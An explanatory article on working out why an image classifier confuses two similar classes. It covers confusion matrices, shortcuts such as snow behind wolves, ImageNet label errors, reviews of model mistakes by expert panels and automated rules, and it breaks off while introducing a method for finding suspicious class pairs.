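# Telling learned shortcuts from genuine class features when an image classifier confuses two similar categories

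## What can make a classifier confuse two classes?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class, such as "wolf" or "taxi", from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights using example images with known labels. The best-known collection is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes, over a million training images, and 50,000 validation images, which are used to measure how well a trained model does on images it was not trained on.

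Image classifiers confuse some pairs of classes more often than others. A typical model may often mistake a husky for a wolf, but almost never for a teapot. Two classes that a model often mixes up, in one direction or both, form a confused pair. An engineer who finds one can collect more photographs or different ones, correct the labels, or merge the two classes. Each remedy works only for some causes of confusion, so the engineer has to identify the cause first.

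### From pixels to a prediction

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers giving each pixel's brightness in red, green and blue. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before into new ones. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger patterns such as an ear or a wheel. The second-to-last layer holds the features, a list of numbers that summarises the image. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) examines a network with 2,048 of these features.

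The final layer turns the features into one score per class, the logit. For a class $k$ and an image $x$ it is a weighted sum:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

Here $\phi_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the image, $w_{kj}$ is the weight of that feature for class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

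For a confused pair, the number to watch is the margin, the logit of class A minus the logit of class B:

$$f_A(x) - f_B(x) = \sum_j (w_{Aj} - w_{Bj})\,\phi_j(x) + (b_A - b_B)$$

A feature moves the margin only by the difference between its two weights. Some invented numbers for a husky standing in snow make the point, with both constants at zero:

| Feature | Strength in the image | Weight for wolf | Weight for husky | Effect on the margin (wolf minus husky) |
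|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed muzzle | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Pale blue eyes | 0.6 | −1.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Snow | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0 | +1.8 |

The wolf logit is 3.2 and the husky logit is 2.9, so the margin is +0.3 and the model predicts "wolf", with a probability of 57% if these are the only two classes. Without the snow, the wolf logit drops to 1.4, the margin to −1.5 and the probability of "wolf" to 18%. The muzzle doesn't contribute to the mistake, because it adds 2.0 to each logit. But the snow adds only 1.8 to the wolf logit, so someone who looked at that logit alone would wrongly conclude that the muzzle was the main cause.

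### Reading a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Every test image adds one to the cell where its row and column meet. Correct predictions pile up on the diagonal, and a confused pair shows up as a large number off it. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, gave a small matrix for three striped cats. They ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with the written names of classes, on ImageNet's training images. Converted from percentages to counts per 1,000 images with each label, the results look like this:

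| Label in ImageNet | Predicted tiger | Predicted tiger cat | Predicted tabby | Predicted another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 992 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Tiger cat | 238 | 69 | 572 | 121 |
| Tabby | 0 | 85 | 764 | 151 |

Of the 1,000 images labelled "tiger cat", the model gets 69 right and calls 572 tabbies and 238 tigers. Of the 1,000 labelled "tiger", it calls none a tiger cat. The confusion between tiger cats and tigers runs one way, which a single averaged figure for the pair (11.9%) would hide. The columns of the confusion matrix matter as well as the rows, because the tiger row looks close to perfect even though 238 of the 1,230 images that the model calls tigers (about 19%) are labelled "tiger cat".

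In this case, most of the confusion comes from the labels. Kisel and colleagues found many photographs of tigers in the "tiger cat" class. The model classifies 23.8% of the class's images as tigers, and they use that share to estimate how many really are. "Tiger cat" and "tabby" are confused for a different reason, which is that many cats fit both definitions. WordNet, the dictionary-like database behind ImageNet's class list, defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat and a tabby as a grey or tawny cat "mottled with black".

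A model can also make a one-way confusion when a cue is more common in one class's training images than in the other's. Neuhaus and colleagues found a bird feeder in 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training images and part of one in another 15%, while no other class in the training set had such feeders. Several classifiers labelled photographs of bees on a feeder as hummingbirds. The same can happen when both classes have the cue. Fireboats and fountains both appear with jets of water, and a model associates the jets with whichever class has them in more training images.

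### Causes in the model and faults in the labels

A cue is any property of an image that the model can use, such as a shape, a texture or a background. A class feature is a cue that is part of what defines the class, even if other classes also have it. A shared feature is a class feature of both classes in the pair. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the class in the training data but is not part of what defines it, and that stops predicting the class when conditions change.

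The standard example of a shortcut causing confusion is snow behind a wolf. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier on 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They made the classifier bad on purpose, to see whether people would notice. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. It misclassified both huskies on snow and wolves without snow, so errors caused by a shortcut need not go in only one direction. If a shortcut is the cause, removing the snow from a husky photograph should restore the right answer. Training on counterexamples, images that break the usual pairing of cue and class, should also reduce the confusion, while adding more photographs gathered in the old way should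 not. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) noted that opportunities for shortcuts persist even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude.

Another possible cause is that the model has seen too few informative examples. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) describe a stove that a strong model mistook for a hamper. They attribute mistakes of this type to an object being unusual for its class and happening to resemble another class. If scarcity is the cause, adding photographs of unusual stoves should help, and so should collecting more photographs in bulk, as long as some of them show unusual stoves. Changing the kitchen around the stove should make little difference. This cause overlaps with the first, since a model that relies on snow has also seen too few huskies in snow.

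The remaining possibility is that the two classes look alike. The sidewinder of North America and the Saharan horned viper evolved separately, but a non-expert can hardly tell them apart. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, corrected one such ImageNet label only after a reverse image search led them to the photographer, a wildlife biologist in Utah. The shared features belong to the animals themselves, so changing the background will not separate the classes. A sharper or closer picture might, if it shows the detail in which they differ. For example, European polecats tend to have darker fur than domestic ferrets and a clearer white face mask. If the picture does not show that detail, training cannot supply it. The expert whom Kisel and colleagues hired to relabel ImageNet's weasel-like animals marked 30% of the validation images labelled "mink" as ambiguous,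 because the animal was too far away or its distinctive parts were hidden.

Then there are faults in the labels, which look exactly like confusion in the matrix.

- **Wrong labels.** Of the 50 validation images labelled "black-footed ferret", one shows a black-footed ferret, and 80% show domestic ferrets. Correcting the labels should shrink the apparent confusion with no change to the model.
- **Overlapping definitions.** ImageNet has one class for laptops and another for notebook computers. OpenCLIP called 44.6% of the laptops notebooks and 17.2% of the notebooks laptops. Merging the classes, or not counting swaps as errors, removes the problem, and new photographs do not.
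- **Several objects in one image.** A photograph of a sports car nearly always shows a car wheel, and each has its own class. Accepting either answer should make the confusion vanish.

Correcting a class name can be enough to fix the confusion. Every validation image in the "canoe" class shows a kayak, and when Kisel and colleagues renamed the class "kayak" for OpenCLIP, the model's accuracy on it rose from 48% to 100%.

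These faults are common enough to be worth ruling out early. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set and judged that about 12% of images had wrong labels, 33.3% had several valid labels and 3.8% showed no ImageNet class at all. Scoring against the new labels, with any valid label accepted, raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.6%, but EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%. Cropping crowded pictures to a single object is a cruder fix than accepting several labels. On crops enlarged as far as possible without touching another labelled object, the models scored roughly 10 to 14 points lower than on whole images, probably because a crop also discards context and often leaves only a minor object.

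### When does a cue count as a shortcut?

A shortcut, as defined above, is a cue that does not belong to the class and fails when conditions change. Researchers disagree about how to apply each criterion. The snow behind the wolf is easy to identify as a shortcut, but two other cases are harder.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) found that players' jerseys mattered more than the ball to a classifier identifying ImageNet's "basketball" class, even though the ball seems the most legitimate cue. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images the researchers inspected.

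Vasudevan and colleagues had a panel of five review a model's apparent errors. In one, the model had called a yellow car a taxi, although only its colour suggested that it was one. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, worked out the city and searched for pictures of its taxis. They found the same car model with the same style of licence plate, so the prediction was right.

**Failure under changed conditions.** Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test images from the same source as the training images but badly on images from a systematically different one. In their toy example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. The training stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures with the same layout correctly but did no better than random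 guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to use location. Similarly, a classifier that relies on snow to identify wolves fails when a husky is standing on snow. The ball is still a reliable cue when a basketball is photographed on a shelf, but a classifier that relies on players' jerseys would fail there.

It is hard to say whether the yellow paint is a shortcut or a genuine feature, because it is good evidence in the city with the bridge but useless in a city with black taxis. Bell and Wang (2024) make this objection more generally in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. No rule generalises to every possible collection of images, so saying that a rule "fails" always assumes some choice of conditions, which researchers rarely state. Testing the same cue in another city and on another continent can lead to opposite conclusions.

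This literature usually calls a correlation "spurious" if a model ought not to use it. In statistics, the word means a correlation without a direct causal explanation. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, works out the idea for text. In the review "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with high ratings. Changing "pizza" to "movie" preserves the sentiment, so the correlation between "pizza" and high ratings is spurious, whereas changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein contrasts this with a purely statistical criterion, under which any single word that predicts the label is spurious, and shows that this criterion would count "delicious" as spurious along with "pizza".

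The same test works on pictures up to a point. Painting snow behind a husky does not make it a wolf, while swapping the basketball for a volleyball does change the right answer. Repainting a taxi does not turn it into a private car, so yellow seems to fail the test, even though the car was painted yellow because it is a taxi. Where the label causes the data in this way, Eisenstein allows the test to be reversed, so that one changes the label and checks whether the feature changes too. In a city that requires yellow taxis, it does. Whether yellow passes therefore depends on whether one treats the label as the cause of the feature or the feature as the cause of the label, a question that Eisenstein calls "somewhat vexed".

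*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines shortcuts in terms of the intended task. A correlation between the target and a feature that isn't relevant to that task is spurious, however strong it is, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decision on such a correlation. The paper distinguishes correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time near water) from those that careless data collection creates (a photographer's signature on the waterbird pictures only). Ribeiro's snow example is a mix of both, since wolves do live in snowy places, but not all of them.

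**Ease of learning.** Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, describe shortcuts as features that are easy to learn but misleading. A core feature, in their terms, takes the same value for two images exactly when the images belong to the same class. To compare two features, they take all pairs of images that differ in one feature and agree in the other, and compute

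$$S = \text{(rate at which the model gives both the same class)} - \text{(rate at which both truly share a class)}$$

For example, a classifier might use only snow to predict the species. On pairs of the same species with different backgrounds, the true classes always agree and the predictions never do, so $S = 0 - 1 = -1$. On pairs of different species with the same background, the predictions always agree and the true classes never do, so $S = 1 - 0 = 1$. The "shortcut bias" is half the difference between the two values, here $(1 - (-1))/2 = 1$, the highest possible. A classifier that always predicts the correct species scores 0 on both sets and has a bias of 0.

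This calculation doesn't include how easy a feature is to learn. Li and colleagues address that separately, in a theorem about which features training picks up first. They also prove that if a core feature exists, any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut relative to it. This makes the notion of a shortcut far too broad for finding the cause of a confusion, since a model that misclassifies unusual stoves or nearly identical snakes would also count as taking a shortcut.

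*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) acknowledges that the literature has no canonical definition of an easy feature. Which features are easy also depends on the model. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali and colleagues (2023) put a white patch in the bottom left corner of every even digit and the bottom right corner of every odd one. At test time the patch appeared at random. A plain fully connected network had learned to rely on the patch and did badly, while a network that cuts the image into pieces and processes each piece separately was unharmed. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that spurious features can substantially slow the learning of the core feature even when they are similarly complex.

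How easy a cue is to learn helps to explain why a model picks it up, but is little help in deciding whether the cue is misleading. Of the three cues, snow is easy to learn and misleading. A round orange ball is probably easy to learn too, but nobody considers it misleading. Yellow is about as easy as a cue gets, and whether it misleads again depends on the city.

Bell and Wang read 65 papers to see how researchers use "spurious" in practice. They found that the statistical meaning seldom determines which correlations researchers call spurious. Researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, does not generalise, is not one a human would use, or does harm. In computer vision, researchers who object on grounds of relevance usually treat the object as relevant and the background as irrelevant. For example, Dammu and Shah (2023), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via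 Robust Visual Concepts*, treat what one expects to be part of the object as core and what merely tends to appear with it as spurious, though they admit that the definition is "a bit vague". Their classifier used tennis courts to identify racquets and tracks to identify trains, even in some pictures with no train.

By that rule, snow doesn't count as a genuine feature, but the ball does, and so does yellow paint, because it is on the car. Judging by human-likeness gives an odder result in the taxi case, because the panel settled the question using a bridge in the background, a cue that a rule about objects and backgrounds would forbid. Whether the jerseys count also depends on the purpose. They are clutter if "basketball" means the ball, but they arguably belong if it means the game.

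### Why the data alone cannot decide

Ribeiro's 20 photographs show the difficulty clearly, because every wolf is pictured with snow and every husky without it. Write $a = 1$ if the animal looks like a wolf and $0$ if it looks like a husky, and $s = 1$ if there is snow and $0$ if not, so that $a = s$ in every training image. A margin of the form $w_a a + w_s s + b$ then equals $(w_a + w_s)\,a + b$ on all of them, so the fit depends on the two weights only through their sum. With $b = -1$, the weights $(2, 0)$, which use only the animal, and $(0, 2)$, which use only the snow, fit the training images equally well, as well as any test images from the same source. They give different answers only when $a \neq s$. For a husky on snow, the first pair of weights gives a margin of −1 and the answer "husky", and the second gives +1 and "wolf". Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about their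 stars and moons, where nothing in the training data identifies shape rather than location as the intended rule.

Counterexamples would help separate a shortcut from a genuine class feature, but they depend on labels from a person who has already decided that a husky on snow is a husky. Steinmann and colleagues show how much rests on that decision, using photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. If the model must classify the habitat instead of the bird in the same photographs, the background becomes the relevant feature and the bird becomes the spurious one. Counterexamples also can't prove that a model should ignore a feature entirely. Private yellow cars in the training set, for example, would prove only that yellow does not guarantee a taxi.

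Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness has no meaningful definition without knowledge of the subject, and Bell and Wang reach a similar view by studying how researchers use the word. But once someone has specified what the class means and where the model will be used, they can still measure whether the model uses the cue and whether the cue fails there. Snow is a shortcut for any task about the animal. The ball is a class feature of basketball, but volleyball shares its roundness, which can cause confusion without any shortcut. The yellow paint is a class feature of taxis for a model used only in the city with the bridge, and a shortcut for one that has to work everywhere.

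## What does inspecting the confused images show?

The simplest way to investigate a confused pair is to look at the photographs the model misclassified. A reviewer can check whether each label fits its photograph and notice patterns, such as snow around most of the huskies that the model classified as wolves. But the reviewer can't tell from the photographs alone whether the model used the snow.

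### Checking the labels first

A model that correctly identifies the animal in a mislabelled photograph is marked wrong, so mislabelled images are concentrated among the errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect by running 103 public classifiers on ImageNet's validation set and comparing the original labels with those from Volkov and colleagues' relabelling.

| Images inspected | Share of the validation set | Wrong labels among them |
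|---|---|---|
| All images | 100% | 11.1% |
| Errors of one ResNet-50, a standard older network | about 25% | 28% |
| Images that all 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers got wrong | 3.8% | 61% |

The figures are linked by the formula

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, $f$ is the share of images in the inspected group, $c$ is the share of all mislabelled images that end up in that group, and $\theta$ is the share of wrong labels within it. For the ResNet-50, $c = 0.28 \times 0.25 / 0.111 \approx 0.63$. So about 63% of the mislabelled images turn up among its errors, compared with roughly 20% of the correctly labelled ones.

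Of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% had a correct label and a single object. Cleaner datasets have the same problem. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 0.8% of the test labels are wrong, but Guo found that one strict combination of models got 13 images wrong and that 7 of those were mislabelled. Good models make few real mistakes on such a dataset, so label faults account for a large share of their apparent errors.

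When an image's label is wrong, the model's prediction may be wrong too. Volkov and colleagues tested ten models on single-object images whose original labels they had rejected, and the models predicted the new label only 36% to 46% of the time. Reviewers therefore have to judge the label and the prediction separately.

Lookalike classes have some of the worst labels. The most extreme case is "black-footed ferret", with only one correct image. The expert whom Kisel and colleagues hired in 2024 also found correct labels on only 68% of the validation images for "mink", 44% for "weasel" and 32% for "polecat". A follow-up study, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), scored several models on 159 of these images against ImageNet's labels and the expert's. With the expert's labels, the accuracy of the largest version of SigLIP 2, which matches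 pictures with text, rose from 67.9% to 91.8%. The accuracy of EVA-02, which learned from ImageNet's labels, rose only from 73.6% to 80.5%.

EVA-02's accuracy also fell on one class, from 74% on the images that ImageNet labels "black-footed ferret" (renamed "domestic ferret" in the study) to 60% on the domestic ferrets that the expert identified. Accuracy fell too for the three other models that relied on ImageNet's training labels, and the study suggests that they had learned the labelling errors. ImageNet's training images for "polecat" include domestic ferrets too, so a network trained on them may well learn to call some ferrets polecats. That confusion is a real model error, and correcting the test labels will not remove it. The label check therefore also has to cover a sample of the training images from both classes.

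The inspection should also include a search for duplicates. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation images with pixel-identical copies in the training set, all under different labels. Most show more than one object or belong to classes that are hard to tell apart. When they retrained a ResNet-50 without the training copies, its accuracy on those validation images rose from 26.9% to 40.2%.

Relabelling is also fallible. According to Guo, the two full relabellings of the validation set disagree about whether the original label is right for 14% of the images. In 2024, Kisel and colleagues compared four earlier efforts and found that 57.2% of the validation images had been reviewed by more than one of them, but the reviewers gave identical labels for only 33% of the validation set.

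### How to inspect a confused pair

Reviewers first need to agree on what the two classes mean. Volkov and colleagues had their annotators review related classes together and write a working definition of each before labelling. This exposed classes whose images did not match their names, such as "ear", which WordNet defines as a spike of grain but which mostly contains corn, on the cob or in other forms. Vasudevan's panel also used the validation images to decide what a class includes, which is risky for a class as badly labelled as "black-footed ferret".

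The wording of the question also affects which labels reviewers accept. ImageNet's original annotators saw a class name and a grid of pictures, and selected those that contained the class. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, repeated this task with several candidate labels per image. For nearly 40% of the images, annotators accepted some other label at least as often as ImageNet's. They accepted far fewer labels when they had to choose between the candidates. For a confused pair, reviewers should therefore choose between "A", "B", "both", "neither" and "can't tell", rather than just confirm or reject the existing label.

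The same form can record what else is in the picture. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked wildlife experts whether each label was correct, with "maybe" as an allowed answer. They also asked whether people or other animals were present, whether the animal was real, and whether the image was a collage or too blurry to identify. The question about people is useful for ferrets and polecats because domestic ferrets often appear indoors or with their owners. For other pairs, the form might include questions about the background, the pose or the distance from the camera.

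Reviewers need to look at correct predictions as well as errors, from both classes. In the invented example below, they look at 40 images of each kind and count the ones with snow.

| Images (40 of each) | With snow, case 1 | With snow, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies that the model calls wolves | 32 | 32 |
| Huskies that the model calls huskies | 30 | 6 |
| Wolves that the model calls wolves | 34 | 34 |
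| Wolves that the model calls huskies | 31 | 8 |

Only case 2 gives a good reason to test whether the model relies on snow. Snow appears in 80% of the errors in both cases, so the first row alone would suggest a shortcut in both. But in case 1, 75% of the correctly classified huskies are also standing in snow, so snow hardly separates the errors from the successes. In case 2, only 15% of the correctly classified huskies are in snow, and the wolves that the model gets wrong are mostly the ones without snow.

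A model can also make a correct prediction by using a misleading cue. Tsipras and colleagues found 650 images in which most annotators thought the main object was not the one ImageNet had labelled, such as a military uniform in a picture labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet. Models still predicted ImageNet's label far more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. The researchers conclude that the models must be using features that people don't consider salient. A review of errors alone would miss most of these images.

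A reviewer who knows that the model said "wolf" may be more likely to see a wolf. Volkov and colleagues showed their annotators predictions without naming the models, and acknowledge that even these anonymous predictions may have influenced them. But predictions also help people notice things. Vasudevan's panel might never have searched for a city's taxis if the model had not called the yellow car a taxi. Reviewers can limit the bias and still use the prediction by recording a judgement before they see it, then noting any change of mind.

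In 2026, Kisel and colleagues rechecked their own corrections to ImageNet's labels using a partly blind design. For each image, annotators saw ImageNet's label, the label from the first round and the predictions of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2, in random order and without their sources. Among the single-object images where the first round had overruled ImageNet and GPT-4o disagreed with the correction, the annotators judged 50.6% of the corrections to be completely wrong. These images were unusually difficult, and seeing GPT-4o's answer among the options could have influenced the annotators, but the result is still a good reason not to rely on one round of careful labelling.

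Using several reviewers can help, because one may notice evidence that the others miss. This sometimes happened on Vasudevan's panel, and the discussion then changed the verdict. Volkov and colleagues checked consistency by giving several annotators the same images without telling them. But more reviewers won't help if none of them can tell a polecat from a ferret. Such pairs need a specialist or a reference such as iNaturalist, a website with expert-verified photographs of wildlife.

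Mixing in images with known answers is an easy way to estimate a reviewer's error rate. Guo's single annotator, who saw no model outputs, missed 4 of the 14 wrong labels among these controls but never rejected a correct one. Guo also tested two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, as judges, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. On ImageNet images that other models had failed on, 86% of the labels they rejected were wrong, and they caught 68% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, a set of web photographs chosen to defeat a ResNet-50, they caught only 1 of the 14 wrong labels that the annotator had found. Models like these can help find suspect labels, but their accepting a label is only weak evidence that it is right.

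Reviewers should write down the suspected cues before they see any heat map or list of concepts from the model, because a cue such as snow is hard to ignore once a picture has highlighted it. They should also look for cues in half of the images and count them in the other half, because a cue can appear often by chance in the images that suggested it. For example, suppose there are five errors and 20 unrelated properties, each present in 30% of the class's images. The chance that a particular property appears in at least four of the five errors is about 3%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 46%.

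### What a panel found in 676 apparent mistakes

In 2022, Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed every apparent mistake that ViT-3B made on 20,000 ImageNet validation images. The model has three billion weights and was trained on a very large image collection, then on ImageNet. Earlier researchers had already listed more than one valid label for an image where necessary, but the model still gave an answer outside the list for 676 images.

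No earlier panel had judged 221 of these answers, so all five reviewers looked at each one. They discussed every image they disagreed on, then voted, counting ties as "unclear". In 140 cases, they decided that the model was right or the listed label was wrong. A second round covered all the remaining mistakes and overturned more of them. In the end, 298 of the 676 (44%) were not clear mistakes, because the answer was correct, the case was unclear or the label was wrong. The panel sorted the other 378 into four categories.

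| Category | Example | Mistakes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained: the model confuses two similar classes | A wall clock called a sundial | 242 | 64.0% |
| Fine-grained, with a class missing from ImageNet's list | A chinchilla called a hamster | 54 | 14.3% |
| Spurious: the predicted object is absent, but its usual surroundings may be there | A desk with a monitor and mouse called a desktop computer | 52 | 13.8% |
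| Non-prototypical: the object is unusual for its class and resembles another | A stove called a hamper | 30 | 7.9% |

The panel rated about 40% of the mistakes as "major", meaning that someone who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. The proportions were similar for a more accurate model, Greedy Soups (12.9% of 249 mistakes were spurious), and for ViT-3B on newly collected photographs (15.1% of 53 mistakes were spurious). Neither difference was statistically significant, although 53 mistakes are too few to rule out a modest difference.

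These percentages describe strong models from 2022, averaged over many class pairs. Most pairs occurred only once or twice among the 378 mistakes, and the two most common, American chameleon with green lizard and Madagascar cat with indri (both lemurs), occurred five times each. The 13.8% is therefore at best a rough starting probability for any particular pair. An engineer studying one pair in a strong model will also need to collect new photographs, because the validation set has only 50 images per class and may contain only a few relevant errors.

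The panel did not review the images blind, because its review tool displayed the prediction, the model's confidence and the accepted labels next to each one. The reviewers also looked only at errors, so they could not compare how often a suspected cue appeared in errors and in correct predictions. They assigned errors to the "spurious" category based on their opinion of what the picture contained, and did not test whether changing the surroundings changed the prediction.

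A more serious problem for confused pairs is that a mistake counts as "fine-grained" if the two classes are similar, whatever cue misled the model. If a model called a husky a wolf because of the snow, the mistake would fit this category, since huskies and wolves look alike. Some of the 242 fine-grained mistakes may therefore be due to shortcuts, and the panel's figures don't show how many.

### Sorting mistakes by rule

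Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, turned the panel's categories into a program and used it to sort the errors of 962 models. The program runs six checks in a fixed order and stops at the first one that applies:

1. If the predicted class means the same as the labelled one or includes it, the prediction counts as correct. "Tusker" is an acceptable answer for an African elephant, for example.
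2. If the prediction matches another object in the image, it also counts as correct.
3. If the predicted class and a correct class are in the same group of similar classes, the error is fine-grained. The researchers made 161 of these groups by hand, asking which classes an untrained person could reasonably confuse.
4. If the image resembles training images from the predicted group, but its best name is not in ImageNet's list, the error is fine-grained with a missing class. The program uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to find the ten most similar training images and to choose the name.
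5. If Vasudevan's panel had marked the image as non-prototypical, the error goes into that category.
6. If the predicted class and a correct class often appear together in other images, the error is spurious. For example, one model predicted "ski" for a picture of a ski mask and mountains with no skis in it.

Any error left over is an unexplained "model failure". The categories go from least to most severe, so an error that fits several always gets the mildest.

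For the sixth check, Peychev and colleagues took 6,622 images with several labels and listed the pairs of classes that appeared together. They dropped pairs that occurred only once and pairs from the same group of similar classes, which left 1,019. Because of the second exclusion, the program can never label an error between two lookalike classes spurious. Restoring those pairs would not change this, since the third check would already have labelled the error fine-grained. The list would still miss the snow shortcut, because it records which classes share an image, and that shortcut arises without wolves and huskies ever appearing together.

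The researchers compared the program's results for ViT-3B with the panel's:

| Panel's category | Total | Program: fine-grained | Program: missing class | Program: non-prototypical | Program: spurious | Program: unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 242 | 192 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Missing class | 54 | 9 | 20 | 0 | 11 | 14 |
| Non-prototypical | 30 | 13 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Spurious | 52 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 23 |
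| Total | 378 | 224 | 49 | 12 | 31 | 62 |

The program explained 316 of the 378 errors, and its category matched the panel's for 231 of them, or 73.1%. Most of the errors are fine-grained, so a rule that called all 316 "fine-grained" would have done almost as well, matching the panel on 217, or 68.7%. For Greedy Soups, the program reached 74.1% and the same rule would have reached 73.2%. The 12 matches in the non-prototypical category are weak evidence of the program's accuracy, since it copied that category from the panel.

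The program does much worse on shortcuts. The panel called 52 errors spurious, and the program gave the same label to 7 of them. It put 22 of the others into the two fine-grained categories and left 23 unexplained. The program called 31 errors spurious in total, and the panel had classified 24 of those differently. For Greedy Soups, the program found 8 of the panel's 32 spurious errors.

The panel's verdicts aren't a perfect standard either. Peychev and colleagues reviewed the 85 explained errors on which the program and the panel disagreed, and thought the panel's category was clearly better in only 32. They were judging their own program, but many of these errors do fit more than one category. So a missed "spurious" label may reflect the program's preference for milder categories as well as a failure to detect the cue.

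The program is more useful for comparing large numbers of models. Fine-grained errors made up as much as 88% of a model's mistakes on images of animals and other organisms, compared with at most 50% for man-made objects. Spurious errors reached 15% of mistakes on man-made objects in the best models, while their share for organisms was smaller and stayed roughly constant as accuracy rose. Animals have many lookalike classes, and the program labels every error between lookalikes as fine-grained, so these results don't show that classifiers rarely use shortcuts to identify animals.

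Peychev and colleagues also compared models by the size of their training sets, which ranged from under 5 million images to more than 500 million. Among models with the same accuracy, those trained on more images had fewer unexplained failures and more fine-grained errors, though the effect was modest. The researchers suggest that larger datasets give a model better features, which help it identify the right group of classes on difficult images, but not always the right class. If so, training on more images may replace some unexplained failures with confusions between similar classes. But the models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how more data would affect a particular pair.

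### From a visible pattern to the cue the model used

Vasudevan and colleagues investigated some spurious errors by looking up the training images most similar to the misclassified ones. In one case, the model had mistaken a hammer for a shovel. The ten nearest training images all showed shovels standing upright outdoors, while no other hammer in the validation set was upright or outdoors.

All the main explanations for a confusion fit this example. The model may have learned to associate the outdoor background with shovels, which would be a shortcut. Its training data may have included too few upright hammers. Or the long handle, a feature that hammers and shovels share, may have outweighed the head. The similar images don't show which explanation is right. The researchers found them using the features the model had before it was trained on ImageNet, and similarity in those features doesn't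 show which part of the picture determined the answer.

Reviewers can also miss a cue. Tsipras and colleagues found pairs of classes that annotators could not tell apart but that models still classified well, probably because the web searches for the two classes had returned pictures that differed in ways people didn't notice. For other pairs, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle", the models also did little better than chance. In those cases the two sets of images probably overlap, and the engineer should consider merging the classes before looking for a shortcut.

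People use context themselves, which can affect the labels. Volkov and colleagues give the example of two photographs of white cream on someone's skin. They labelled one "sunscreen" because of the beach and the bikini, and the other "body paint" because of the festival-like background, although either label could fit either picture. Kisel and colleagues noted in 2026 that people often recognise polecats by their surroundings rather than by the animal's own features. A reviewer who does this will mark a model's answer as correct even if the model relied only on the forest in the background.

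Finding the cue therefore requires measuring the model itself, for example by using concept attribution to calculate how much each recognisable pattern contributes to the margin. Pictures that separate the candidate cues also help, such as one of the hammer lying flat on a lawn and another of it standing upright on a workbench.

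## Can suspicious class pairs be found automatically?

A confusion matrix can't reveal that a model relies on snow to tell wolves from huskies if no test photograph shows a husky on snow or a wolf without it. Researchers have therefore built methods that search the model itself for suspicious links between classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, so these methods are meant to produce a list short enough for a person to check.

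### Close in the model, distant in meaning

Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis (FSCA), a method from 2023, looks for pairs of classes that have very different meanings but whose logits respond to the same images. These classes may share a hidden factor, such as a background or a watermark.

The first step measures how strongly each class's logit responds to the other class's top images, using a distance from *DORA* (2022). FSCA splits the 50,000 validation images into ten blocks of 5,000 and, for each class, takes the image with the highest logit from each block. This makes the sample less dependent on a few extreme pictures. In a small network that *DORA* examined, for example, the images with the highest "Siberian husky" logits were dogsled scenes with several dogs.

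FSCA then rescales every class's logit to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over all the images. Write $S_i$ for the top images of class $i$, and $\bar f_j(S_i)$ for the average rescaled logit of class $j$ on them. Each pair of classes gets two vectors:

$$r_{ij} = \big(\bar f_i(S_i),\ \bar f_j(S_i)\big), \qquad r_{ji} = \big(\bar f_i(S_j),\ \bar f_j(S_j)\big)$$

The functional distance depends on the angle between them:

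$$d_F(i,j) = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \cos(r_{ij}, r_{ji})}{2}}$$

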